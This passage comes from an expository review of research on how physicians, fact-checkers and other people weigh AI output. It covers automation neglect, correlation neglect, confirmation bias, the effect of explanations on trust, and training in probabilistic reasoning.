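Radiologists also differed from one another, and 48% did better on average with the model. Neither experience nor accuracy without the model reliably predicted who would benefit. Martin (2026) reports in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* that radiologists gained more if they judged their own skill more accurately.

### The expert panel as a standard

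All these results depend on what counts as a correct answer. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to judge every case from the X-ray and clinical history, and counted a finding as present if the average of their probabilities was above 50%. The researchers had few alternatives, because only imaging, surgery or autopsy can confirm a finding such as an enlarged heart, and physicians order further tests mainly for patients they already suspect of having a disease.

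"Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with experts. If the model picks up something real that human readers tend to miss, scoring against the panel counts the model as wrong and the radiologists who ignored it as right. The panel also had the patient's history, which the model did not use, so the comparison with radiologists may understate how well the model read the image alone.

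The main results held when the researchers removed cases where the panel's judgment was unclear, when they used the panel's average probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, and when they lowered the cutoff to 30%. These checks make it unlikely that a few borderline cases produced the results, but they can't rule out mistakes the panel's experts share with other radiologists.

### When it is better to keep people and models apart

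If people misuse a model's output, it may be best to have either a person or the model decide each case alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case of suspected cloudiness in the lungs, taking account of errors and the cost of radiologists' time. Even if a missed finding is very harmful, the best arrangement has radiologists read only about half the cases, and most of those without the model. If radiologists were perfectly rational, the best arrangement would have them read many more cases with the model.

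*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) examines mathematically when a model helps someone who ignores the overlap between its information and their own. The model helps if the benefit of the new information in its output exceeds the harm from counting the shared information twice.

- When the overlap is small, even an imperfect reader gains from seeing the output.
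- At intermediate levels, a weak model makes her worse, but a strong enough one makes her better.
- When the overlap is large, she never gains from seeing the output, so either she or the model should decide alone.

In this theory, improving a model does not necessarily reduce the share of its information that the reader already has. If people don't learn to use models better, the model alone eventually does best at every level of overlap. This conclusion assumes that people always treat the model's output as fully independent. The overlap would do less harm to someone who discounted the output, as the radiologists did.

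### Danish physicians and two tests of equal accuracy

The radiology experiment can't show whether people would have underweighted equally good evidence from a more familiar source. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) tested this with 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. For each of six fictional patients with symptoms of a urinary tract infection, the physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and then gave a new estimate.

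The researchers randomly assigned physicians to two groups. One group received results from a dipstick, a urine test strip that physicians use routinely. The other received results from a hypothetical AI tool that predicted the laboratory result from the patient's records. The researchers told each group that its test had 80% sensitivity and 60% specificity, so both tests had a likelihood ratio of 2 for a positive result and one-third for a negative result.

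Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result, but by only about 11 points after an AI result, which is 41% less. The estimated weights imply the following answers for a physician who starts at 50%:

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian answer | 67% | 25% |
| Weight on the dipstick | 1.07 | 1.12 |
| Answer with the dipstick | 68% | 23% |
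| Weight on the AI | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Answer with the AI | 65% | 35% |

A negative result is stronger evidence than a positive one, because the test misses only 20% of infections but gives a false alarm for 40% of patients without one. Physicians took this into account when the result came from the dipstick, but with the AI they changed their estimates by the same amount after either result. Huang and colleagues think this is because physicians are taught that the dipstick is better at ruling infections out than at confirming them, and have no such rule for a new AI tool. A general tendency to underreact to strong evidence can't explain the difference, because the evidence from both sources was equally strong.

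The average weights combine physicians who ignored the AI with physicians who used it. Huang and colleagues classed physicians as non-adopters if they changed their estimate by less than three points for at least four of the six patients. By this measure, 34.1% ignored the AI, compared with 6.7% who ignored the dipstick. The other physicians responded to a positive AI result as strongly as to a positive dipstick, but still gave negative AI results too little weight.

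Non-adopters tended to work in clinics that used video and email consultations less, but they did not differ clearly in age, gender or the quality of their prescribing. When asked what had influenced their decisions, non-adopters were more likely to say that they distrusted the tool in general or to complain that they couldn't see how it worked. Nobody mentioned legal liability, although doctors might in a country where patients sue more often.

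Two equally accurate tests can add different amounts to what a physician already knows. The AI tool used patients' records, and the physicians had already read about each patient's other illnesses and current prescriptions. If their first estimates reflected some of the same information, they had good reason to change those estimates less after an AI result than after a dipstick result. This could justify part of the 41% gap. It wouldn't explain why a third of physicians hardly changed their estimates, or why those who used the tool discounted only its negative results.

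### Counting a dipstick twice

Huang and colleagues tested correlation neglect directly by showing physicians three more patients, each with an AI result and a dipstick result that agreed. Some physicians read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, while others read that it had not, which made the dipstick separate evidence. Suppose the AI has a likelihood ratio of 2 and the dipstick 1.4. A physician who starts at 50% should move to 74% after two independent positive results, but only to 67% if the AI already makes full use of the dipstick.

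Given the physicians' own first estimates, those who knew about the overlap should have moved 7.3 points less on average. But the two groups moved almost equally far, and the confidence interval ruled out a difference of more than about 3 points in either direction. A reminder of the overlap appeared on every screen, so forgetting is unlikely to be the reason. Fewer than 30% of physicians said they could interpret the dipstick more accurately than the AI, and excluding them did not change the result.

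The errors also affected treatment. Physicians who had planned to prescribe antibiotics were 15 percentage points less likely to drop the plan after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. In patients with mild symptoms, they prescribed almost twice as often when a positive AI result came with a positive dipstick that the AI had already used. Distrusting a negative AI result and double-counting the dipstick could both cause harm, because unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistance.

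More than three-quarters of the physicians thought it important to see the dipstick result separately. Showing people a model's inputs may therefore satisfy them but also give them another chance to count the same evidence twice.

The physicians had no chance to learn from using the tool. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham et al., 2026) analyzed hospital data on more than 100,000 scans and found that radiologists at first rejected 30% of an AI's positive results for blood clots in the lungs, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected about half. The trend could mean that automation neglect fades with use, but radiologists might also have become less careful, and the rejection rates don't show whether the radiologists or the AI were right.

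### Fact-checkers who trusted themselves too much

People can also underuse a model because they overestimate their own evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability from GPT-4o, could search the web and learned the correct answer after each statement.

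They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI's probability was 50%, they were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment was useful there. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying the AI.

To find out why, the researchers had a second group judge some statements with the AI's probabilities and others without them, and compared the answers. Participants responded to the AI about as strongly as they should have (*b* in the weighted formula was about right), but too strongly to what they knew or had found themselves (*d* was too high). Their stated probabilities also suggest overconfidence. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and 16% of those they called definitely true were false.

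Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, and a participant finds weak evidence against it, with a likelihood ratio of one-half. She should conclude that the statement is 67% likely to be true. If she overestimates the strength of her evidence and uses a likelihood ratio of one-sixth instead, she ends at 40% and calls the statement false, overruling the AI even though she gave its probability the right weight.

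The radiologists and the fact-checkers both gave the model too little weight relative to their own evidence, so *b* was less than *d* in both experiments. But comparing each weight with 1 shows that they made different mistakes. The fact-checkers' error was about their own evidence, so telling them how accurate the AI is would not correct it.

Moehring, who worked on both experiments, suggested in an interview with Krass (2025), *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them*, that radiologists learn through long practice how much their own readings are worth. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in the model, the task and the feedback people received. The fact-checking analysis assumes that people who put in the same effort have equally good information, and the researchers had not preregistered it.

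Other evidence supports a link between overconfidence and underuse. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), participants who were helped to judge their own accuracy rejected good advice less often, but they did not accept bad advice any less often. This is what one would expect if overconfidence mainly makes people keep their wrong answers.

Overconfidence does more harm as models improve. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in this task, even the best division of work between people and the model would be negligibly more accurate than the model alone.

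### Which mistake costs more

Two studies of medical diagnosis found that rejecting correct AI advice harmed performance more than following wrong advice. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024), 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees looked for bleeding in 50 head scans, with and without AI advice. Under-reliance on correct advice was associated with high uncertainty. *Calibrating Reliance* covered six diagnostic tasks and more than 300 medical professionals, who answered first and then saw the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by only two percentage points, and they rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice.

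This is partly arithmetic. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, a physician is right on 80, and their errors are independent. The AI could correct her on 18 cases and mislead her on 8. If she rejects half of the good advice and accepts half of the bad advice, she is equally bad at recognizing both, but she loses 9 correct answers through under-reliance and only 4 through over-reliance.

The calculation counts every mistake equally. If wrong advice leads physicians to miss bleeding in the brain while right advice mostly saves healthy patients from a second scan, over-reliance could still be the more harmful error.

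### How people can give a model both too much weight and too little

Many experiments on automation bias counted how often people followed wrong output. A person can follow wrong output often and still give the model too little weight. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 40% chance of pneumonia, and the model then flags the case with a likelihood ratio of 4. If she gives the flag half its proper weight, she ends at 57% instead of 73% and changes her answer to "pneumonia". Among 100 patients like this, about 27 do not have pneumonia, and an experimenter who looks only at those patients will conclude that she relies on the model too much.

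The formula for weights also assumes that the model's output doesn't affect a person's own evidence. A radiologist who searches an X-ray less carefully because the model flagged nothing has less evidence of her own to weigh. She may miss a tumor as a result, then give too little weight to a flag on the next X-ray. The same person can therefore make omission errors and show automation neglect on the same day, so a single figure for "trust in AI" would not describe her.

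The same weight can also produce either error, depending on how much the model's evidence overlaps with the person's. With a weight of 0.26, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 4 multiplies a person's odds by about 1.4. This is too little if the flag is entirely new evidence, and too much if nearly all of it repeats what she has already seen. An experimenter who used the full likelihood ratio as the benchmark would report under-weighting in both cases.

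The weight physicians give an AI also depends on what it is compared with. In the earlier experiment with chest X-rays by Gaube and colleagues, physicians followed the same advice equally often whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from an experienced radiologist. The Danish physicians gave an AI less weight than a test they used every day. Both results make sense if people treat an unfamiliar AI much like an unfamiliar colleague, but trust it less than a tool they know well.

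People's knowledge of the task also affects which error they make. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, participants answering alone were right on little more than a third of the questions, so they had little reason to overrule the AI. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers available, and the teams reached an accuracy of 81.7%. Radiologists have spent years forming their own judgements and have more reason to stick to them. But people in the same profession can differ widely. In the Danish results, a third of the physicians ignored the tool while others responded fully to its positive results.

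What people know about the model can also change the direction of the error. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), participants accepted too much wrong advice from an AI that stated more confidence than its accuracy justified. Helping them recognize its overconfidence led them to accept less of the wrong advice but also to reject more of the right advice.

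## Confirmation bias and the pull of explanations

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits what one already believes, and to interpret evidence so that it fits. It can affect how people use a model in two ways. A physician who already suspects pneumonia might trust the model when its output supports her suspicion and dismiss it when it doesn't. Or she might have no opinion until the model labels the patient, and then interpret later evidence to fit that label.

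### Accepting output that fits a prior belief

Keeping one's answer when a model disagrees is not always a bias. Suppose a physician thinks a patient has a 70% chance of pneumonia, and the model has 80% sensitivity and specificity. Her estimate should rise to 90% if the model flags pneumonia and fall to 37% if it doesn't. Her prior affects her final estimate, but the weight she gives the output (*b*) should be 1 in both cases. She shows confirmation bias if she gives more weight to output that agrees with her. If she gives a missing flag only half its proper weight, her estimate falls only to 54%, and she still answers "pneumonia".

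Two experiments on public-sector decisions tested for this bias and for automation bias. Participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. Neither experiment showed evidence of automation bias. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction made no significant difference.

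This pattern is called *selective adherence*. It could lead to unequal treatment even if an algorithm makes the same number of mistakes about each group, because people would correct its mistakes about one group and accept its mistakes about the other. However, the pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with Dutch civil servants. The researchers suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made officials more alert to the problem.

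In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock AI system about where to close off the area around a crime. Officers trusted and followed the recommendations more when these matched their own professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations had no effect on trust. The researchers concluded that the officers were prone to confirmation bias rather than automation bias. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) reports the same pattern among psychologists who received AI advice on triage.

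Someone who doesn't know how good a system is should trust it more when it agrees with them. Suppose an officer is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question. He thinks the system is equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or worthless (right half the time). If it agrees with him, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 60%. If it disagrees, the chance falls to 34%. The officers' higher trust in matching recommendations is therefore not enough to show a bias. An experimenter would also need to show that their trust changed by more than this kind of calculation justifies.

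### Reading outcomes through a model's label

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians who could see their patients' outcomes would notice that an AI's labels were wrong. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labeled half of them highly sensitive to a new treatment and half "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to treat each patient, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because recovery rates were the same in both groups.

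The treatment worked in the first experiment, which had 105 physicians. In the second, which had 118, patients recovered just as often without it. At the end, physicians rated the treatment's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the recovery rate with treatment minus the rate without it.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery rate with treatment | 70% | 70% |
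| Recovery rate without treatment | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

The label influenced what physicians saw as well as how they interpreted it. In the first experiment, an average physician treated 27 "highly sensitive" patients, of whom about 19 recovered, and 17 "lowly sensitive" patients, of whom about 12 recovered. The recovery rate was about 70% in both groups, but a physician who remembers the number of successes rather than the rate will think the label was right. In both experiments, physicians who treated more of the "lowly sensitive" patients also rated the treatment as more effective for them.

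Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the label might have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease. In the first experiment, the outcomes were also weak evidence against the label. Suppose a physician is 90% sure that the label is right, and takes it to mean that the treatment cures 80% of one group and 60% of the other. The outcomes she sees are about three times as probable if the label is worthless as they are if it is right, so she should still be 75% sure of it.

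This defense doesn't work for the second experiment. The average physician left 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and saw about 13 of them recover, which is strong evidence that the treatment did little. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians may have looked only at the patients they treated. They could make that mistake without an AI, so the gap of about 20 points between the two groups is a better measure of the label's own effect.

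Most of the physicians' patients healed, which is why a useless treatment could look effective. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) incorrectly says that the physicians overlooked evidence that their patients had not healed.

The physicians also may not have deferred to the AI because it was an AI. In the first experiment, neither their attitudes toward AI nor their view of this one's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the treatment. The same researchers had earlier found the same pattern among lay people who were not explicitly told that the classification came from an AI. A label from any apparent authority might have had the same effect.

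### Lay people and persuasive explanations

An explanation gives people reasons to believe a label. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects lay people and physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

The 623 lay participants judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI classified 10 of them correctly. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI, a set of similar images, or a language model's written explanation. The table shows how much the AI's help changed participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

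| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language model's explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Of all the formats, written explanations produced both the largest gain when the AI was right and the largest loss when it was wrong. In every format, the loss from a wrong prediction was about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain from a right one. This suggests that the formats differed in how strongly they pushed people toward the AI's answer, and that none made the AI's errors much easier to recognize.

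Being pushed toward the AI's answer usually helped these participants. They were right 69.7% of the time alone and 75.8% with the AI, but would have reached 83.3% by copying it every time. If people responded similarly to other AIs, written explanations would lead to more accurate decisions than the bare prediction whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The extra harm from wrong predictions was only just statistically significant, and the formats did not differ significantly in overall accuracy.

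When the AI was wrong, written explanations weakened the relationship between participants' confidence and their accuracy. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that people were more confident in their wrong answers when a language model helped them, and that they found vague explanations more convincing.

In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma. The language model's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. A layperson can see that this is true but doesn't know how uneven a harmless mole can be. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a remark leads people to reinterpret an ambiguous image to fit the AI's answer, which would be the second form of confirmation bias. They also note that their instructions to the language model may have made its explanations sound more confident.

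### Whether physicians were more resistant

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph. The physicians' first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The AI's wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and the researchers concluded that physicians resist bad advice.

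But people who are right only 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. If a physician replaces her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis, she has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs, so the physicians would have done far better by copying it. Their resistance therefore looks more like under-reliance than good judgment.

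The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. They called participants "deferential" if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong, and found more such people among the students. But each participant saw only two or three of these cases. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a 74% chance of getting them all wrong. The measure therefore can't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Lack of knowledge could also explain why "deferential" participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

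Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone, but chance could easily explain the difference. The explanations seemed to help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with explanations and 0.08 without AI.

Some participants saw the AI's answer before forming a view, while others made their own diagnosis first. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for either lay people or physicians. Among lay people, seeing the AI first raised the share of "deferential" participants by an average of 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in those who saw written explanations. With 153 physicians spread over eight conditions, that is about four people. The published abstract, listed by Stanford University,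 states only that seeing the AI first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

### How accurate an explained answer seems

Khanna, Wang and colleagues measured how much explanations increase people's trust in *AI Transparency Paradox*. They asked 257 medical students in China to diagnose 15 cases each. For each case, the students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then revised their probabilities. A random half of the students also saw GPT-4o's reasons. Its advice was right 73.4% of the time.

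The researchers used each change in a student's probabilities to calculate how accurate the AI would have to be to justify that change under Bayes' rule. They assumed that when the AI is wrong, it is equally likely to pick any of the four wrong diagnoses. A recommendation from an AI with 73% accuracy then has a likelihood ratio of about 11. A student who gives a diagnosis a 30% chance should raise it to 82% if the AI recommends it. If she raises it to 93%, she is treating the AI as about 88% accurate.

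| Accuracy the students' changes implied | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Without an explanation | 83.9% | 75.8% |
| With an explanation | 88.2% | 79.2% |

Explanations made students trust the AI more but hardly improved their ability to tell good advice from bad. When the AI was right, students overestimated its accuracy by 10.9 points without explanations and by 15.2 points, the study's headline figure, with them. The increase was about 4 points when the AI was right and 3 when it was wrong.

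This benchmark assumes that students knew how accurate the AI was. It also does not account for any overlap between the AI's advice and the students' own reading of the same case description, which would make their over-reliance worse than estimated.

Explanations did the most harm when students had been right and the AI's advice was wrong. The probability these students gave the correct diagnosis fell from about 80% to 36% without an explanation and to 21% with one. But explanations helped students who had been wrong and received correct advice. Their final probability for the correct diagnosis was 88% with an explanation and 75% without one. Because the AI was usually right, explanations improved accuracy by about 3 points overall.

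Showing the AI's uncertainty did not prevent the harm. Some students saw a single recommended diagnosis, while others saw the AI's probabilities for several. Without explanations, students who saw probabilities treated wrong advice as 72% accurate, compared with 80% for those who saw a single diagnosis. With explanations, the figures were 80% for students who saw probabilities and 79% for those who saw a single diagnosis. The explanations seem to have cancelled the caution that the probabilities encouraged.

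### Three kinds of answer for radiologists

The form of an explanation may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases each. One group worked alone. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

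Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. They also beat the group shown only the diagnosis by 7.2 points and the group shown the list by 9.7. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

Their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the first item on the list 80% of the time, the step-by-step answer 30.4% of the time, and the bare diagnosis, which had almost no explanation, 30.6% of the time. Step-by-step reasoning therefore looks helpful compared with the list, but no better than the bare diagnosis.

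GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step. It was right on 80% of cases, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the first item on the list. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage among the cases GPT-4 got right in every format or wrong in every format. However, this check excludes the cases where the format changed whether GPT-4 was right, and the advantage remained in a statistical model that adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy. Still, some of the 12.2 points probably came from better advice rather than better use of it.

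The list's poor performance was surprising because physicians often write such lists to avoid settling on one diagnosis too early. In three of the seven cases where the first item was wrong, the correct diagnosis was further down the list. The researchers suggest that five named options make a list seem complete, so radiologists stop looking for others.

### When explanations help people catch errors

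Explanations help people catch a model's errors if wrong answers tend to come with reasons that people can recognize as bad. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and a reader finds a flaw in 60% of its explanations for wrong answers and 10% of those for right ones. The chance that an answer is right falls to 40% if she finds a flaw and rises to 90% if she doesn't. But if she can't tell good reasons from bad, her estimate should stay at 80% however convincing the explanation sounds.

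Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful only if they let people verify the answer. If an AI takes a figure from a company report, its explanation could give the page number, and anyone could check it. To check an explanation of a diagnosis, the reader needs to know what the disease looks like. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can compare an explanation with what they know, but for less experienced people "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them".

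Dermatologists have the knowledge to make that comparison for melanoma. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone to 82.7%. Thirty-four improved and 20 got worse. The averages include cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so some of the gain could have come from dermatologists following good advice more often. An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations made dermatologists trust the AI more and feel surer of their diagnoses.

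Professional experience doesn't help people judge a prediction if the explanation contains nothing they can check. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested text, visual and combined explanations of a crime-prediction AI system on retired police officers and lay people. The combined version made the officers trust the system more but did not improve their decisions. An officer may know a lot about crime and still be unable to tell from an explanation whether a forecast for next week is right.

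## Training people to reason with probabilities

People neglect base rates when a model flags a patient, and they anchor on risk scores. They make the same errors when no model is involved, such as when they judge a witness's identification of a cab or make an estimate after seeing a wheel of fortune spun. Training that improves their reasoning about probability in general might therefore help them read a model's output too. Whether it does depends on how long the effect lasts and on whether people can apply the lesson to problems that look different from the ones they practised.

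### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

One well-studied method replaces percentages with counts of people. Steib, Büchter and colleagues, in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning*, give the example of a prenatal test in a group where 3% of pregnancies involve Down syndrome. The test is positive in 75% of those pregnancies and in 5% of the others. With percentages, the chance of Down syndrome after a positive result is:

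(3% × 75%) ÷ (3% × 75% + 97% × 5%) = 32%

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 pregnant women, 300 have a child with Down syndrome, and 225 of those 300 test positive. Of the other 9,700 women, 485 test positive. So of the 710 women who test positive, 225, or 32%, have a child with Down syndrome.

Psychologists call such counts *natural frequencies*. A reader given these counts needs only one addition and one division. A reader given percentages must also work out the 97%, multiply within each group and decide which product to divide by which sum. The counts already include the base rate, so the reader can't forget it, and they show that false positives outnumber true ones because the unaffected group is so much larger. Writing "75 out of 100" and "5 out of 100" lacks this advantage because each figure describes a separate group of 100, which leaves out the base rate.

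Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage introduced natural frequencies to this research in 1995. In their experiments, people reasoned correctly on 16% of problems that gave percentages and 46% of problems that gave natural frequencies. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined 20 years of this research and found the same advantage but lower scores. On average, 4% of people solved the problems with percentages and 24% solved them with natural frequencies.

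Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many people who failed to solve these problems had converted the counts back into percentages and then had to do the harder calculation. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that natural frequencies helped mainly those who were already good with numbers.

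### Teaching people to make the conversion

In most of those experiments, the researchers had already turned the percentages into counts. A user who reads that a model has 80% sensitivity has to do this herself, but people can learn how. In 2001, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested a short computer tutorial that taught some participants to turn percentages into counts and others to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. Both groups transferred their method to new problems equally well, but those who learned to use counts improved more at first and kept more of the improvement.

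In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio and his colleagues taught 113 students to solve a mammogram problem with either Bayes' theorem, a table, a grid or a tree. All four groups did equally well on new problems immediately afterwards, but four weeks later the students who had learned the theorem solved fewer than the others. Someone who remembers only to imagine 10,000 people can work out the rest, which is harder to do from a half-forgotten formula.

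In a larger trial, Steib and colleagues randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses, which took 32 minutes on average, or to no course. The students then solved problems that gave percentages and no diagram, on the same day and again about eight weeks later. One course taught natural frequencies alone. Another added a *double tree*, a diagram that splits a population by illness and then by test result, then rejoins the branches to show the total number of positive and negative results. The table gives the estimated share of correct answers for a student with average school grades in mathematics.

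| Course | Before | Same day | Eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies with a double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Natural frequencies alone | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| None | 15% | 26% | 25% |

Students who took no course still improved by about 10 points, perhaps because they had practised on the earlier test. Students who learned natural frequencies alone had a 30-point advantage over them on the same day, but only a 9-point advantage eight weeks later. For students taught with the double tree, the advantage fell from 46 points to 32 over the same period.

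This trial supports natural frequencies less strongly than the earlier trials did. A course modeled on school lessons, which used a tree diagram filled with percentages, worked about as well as natural frequencies alone. A course that drew natural frequencies as areas of a square did no better, so adding just any diagram is not enough. The double tree may work because it shows the total number of positive results, which the reader has to divide by.

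In the trial, only the double tree worked equally well at every level of mathematical ability, which makes it the better choice for a mixed group of users. LMU's summary of the trial, *Probability training preventing errors of reasoning in medicine and law*, overstates the difference by saying that the trees used in schools help only students with particularly advanced mathematical knowledge. The school-style course also helped students with average grades.

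Steib and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the correct answer, so a student who said 35% when the answer was 32% was marked wrong. That error would hardly matter to a patient, so more students may have understood the problems well enough to act sensibly than these scores suggest.

Training on simple problems can also carry over to harder ones. After people learned to use natural frequencies on problems with a single yes-or-no test, they solved 40% of problems in which the evidence could take three values and 81% of problems with two pieces of evidence. The second type resembles a physician's task of combining a model's flag with a laboratory result.

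Evidence for other diagrams is weaker. In *The Effect of Visualization on Students’ Understanding of Probability Concepts* (2025), students who learned with a bar display gave more accurate answers on a long-term assessment. They had also been more accurate before the training, so the display may not have caused the later difference.

### Games and videos about bias

Another approach is to teach people about the biases themselves. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) compared a 30-minute video with a detective game that took about an hour. Both explained several biases and suggested remedies, such as considering a different starting number or thinking about base rates. The game also had players make decisions, showed them how biased those decisions had been, and gave them practice problems with feedback.

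One experiment covered anchoring and representativeness, among other biases, and 238 people completed the training. A separate experiment with 243 people covered confirmation bias. The table shows how much bias fell from its level before the training, measured in effect sizes. By convention, an effect size of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The later test was after 12 weeks for anchoring and representativeness and after eight weeks for confirmation bias.

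| Bias | Game, same day | Game, later | Video, same day | Video, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Representativeness | 1.51 | 1.05 | 1.80 | 1.09 |
| Confirmation bias | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game reduced confirmation bias more than the video did, but the two worked equally well against anchoring, so the game's practice and personal feedback had no measurable added benefit against anchoring. Learning to recognize a bias was also different from learning to avoid it. In the confirmation bias experiment, people who had just watched the video scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognizing biases, while people who had just played the game scored 59, even though the players' own answers were less biased.

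Morewedge and colleagues tested whether the training transferred by giving players six kinds of confirmation-bias problem, only three of which the game taught. Players also improved on the untaught kinds, and eight weeks later they did about as well on those as on the taught ones. This is better evidence of general learning than a second test on familiar problems would be.

However, everyone in these experiments received some training. Steib's students improved by about 10 points without training, so part of the fall in bias may come from taking a similar test twice. Someone who has just watched a video about anchoring can also guess what the test measures. The comparison between game and video avoids both problems, because both groups took the same tests and knew what the training was about.

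A lower anchoring score also isn't always an improvement for someone who uses a model. A physician trained to resist anchors might also resist a calibrated model's number, replacing anchoring with automation neglect. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to give trained people both worthless and informative numbers, and check that training reduced the influence of the worthless numbers but not of the informative ones.

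### An unannounced test

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the game's effect would survive when nobody reminded people of it. Students at HEC Paris, a business school, signed up for a game session that covered confirmation bias. Some had already played when they worked on a business case in one of their ordinary classes, and others had not. The case had no stated connection to the game.

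Each student had to decide whether a racing team should enter a race. The potential winnings favored racing, and a graph of past engine failures seemed to show no clear link between failures and temperature. Only students who compared this graph with one of races without failures could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The researchers modeled the case on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

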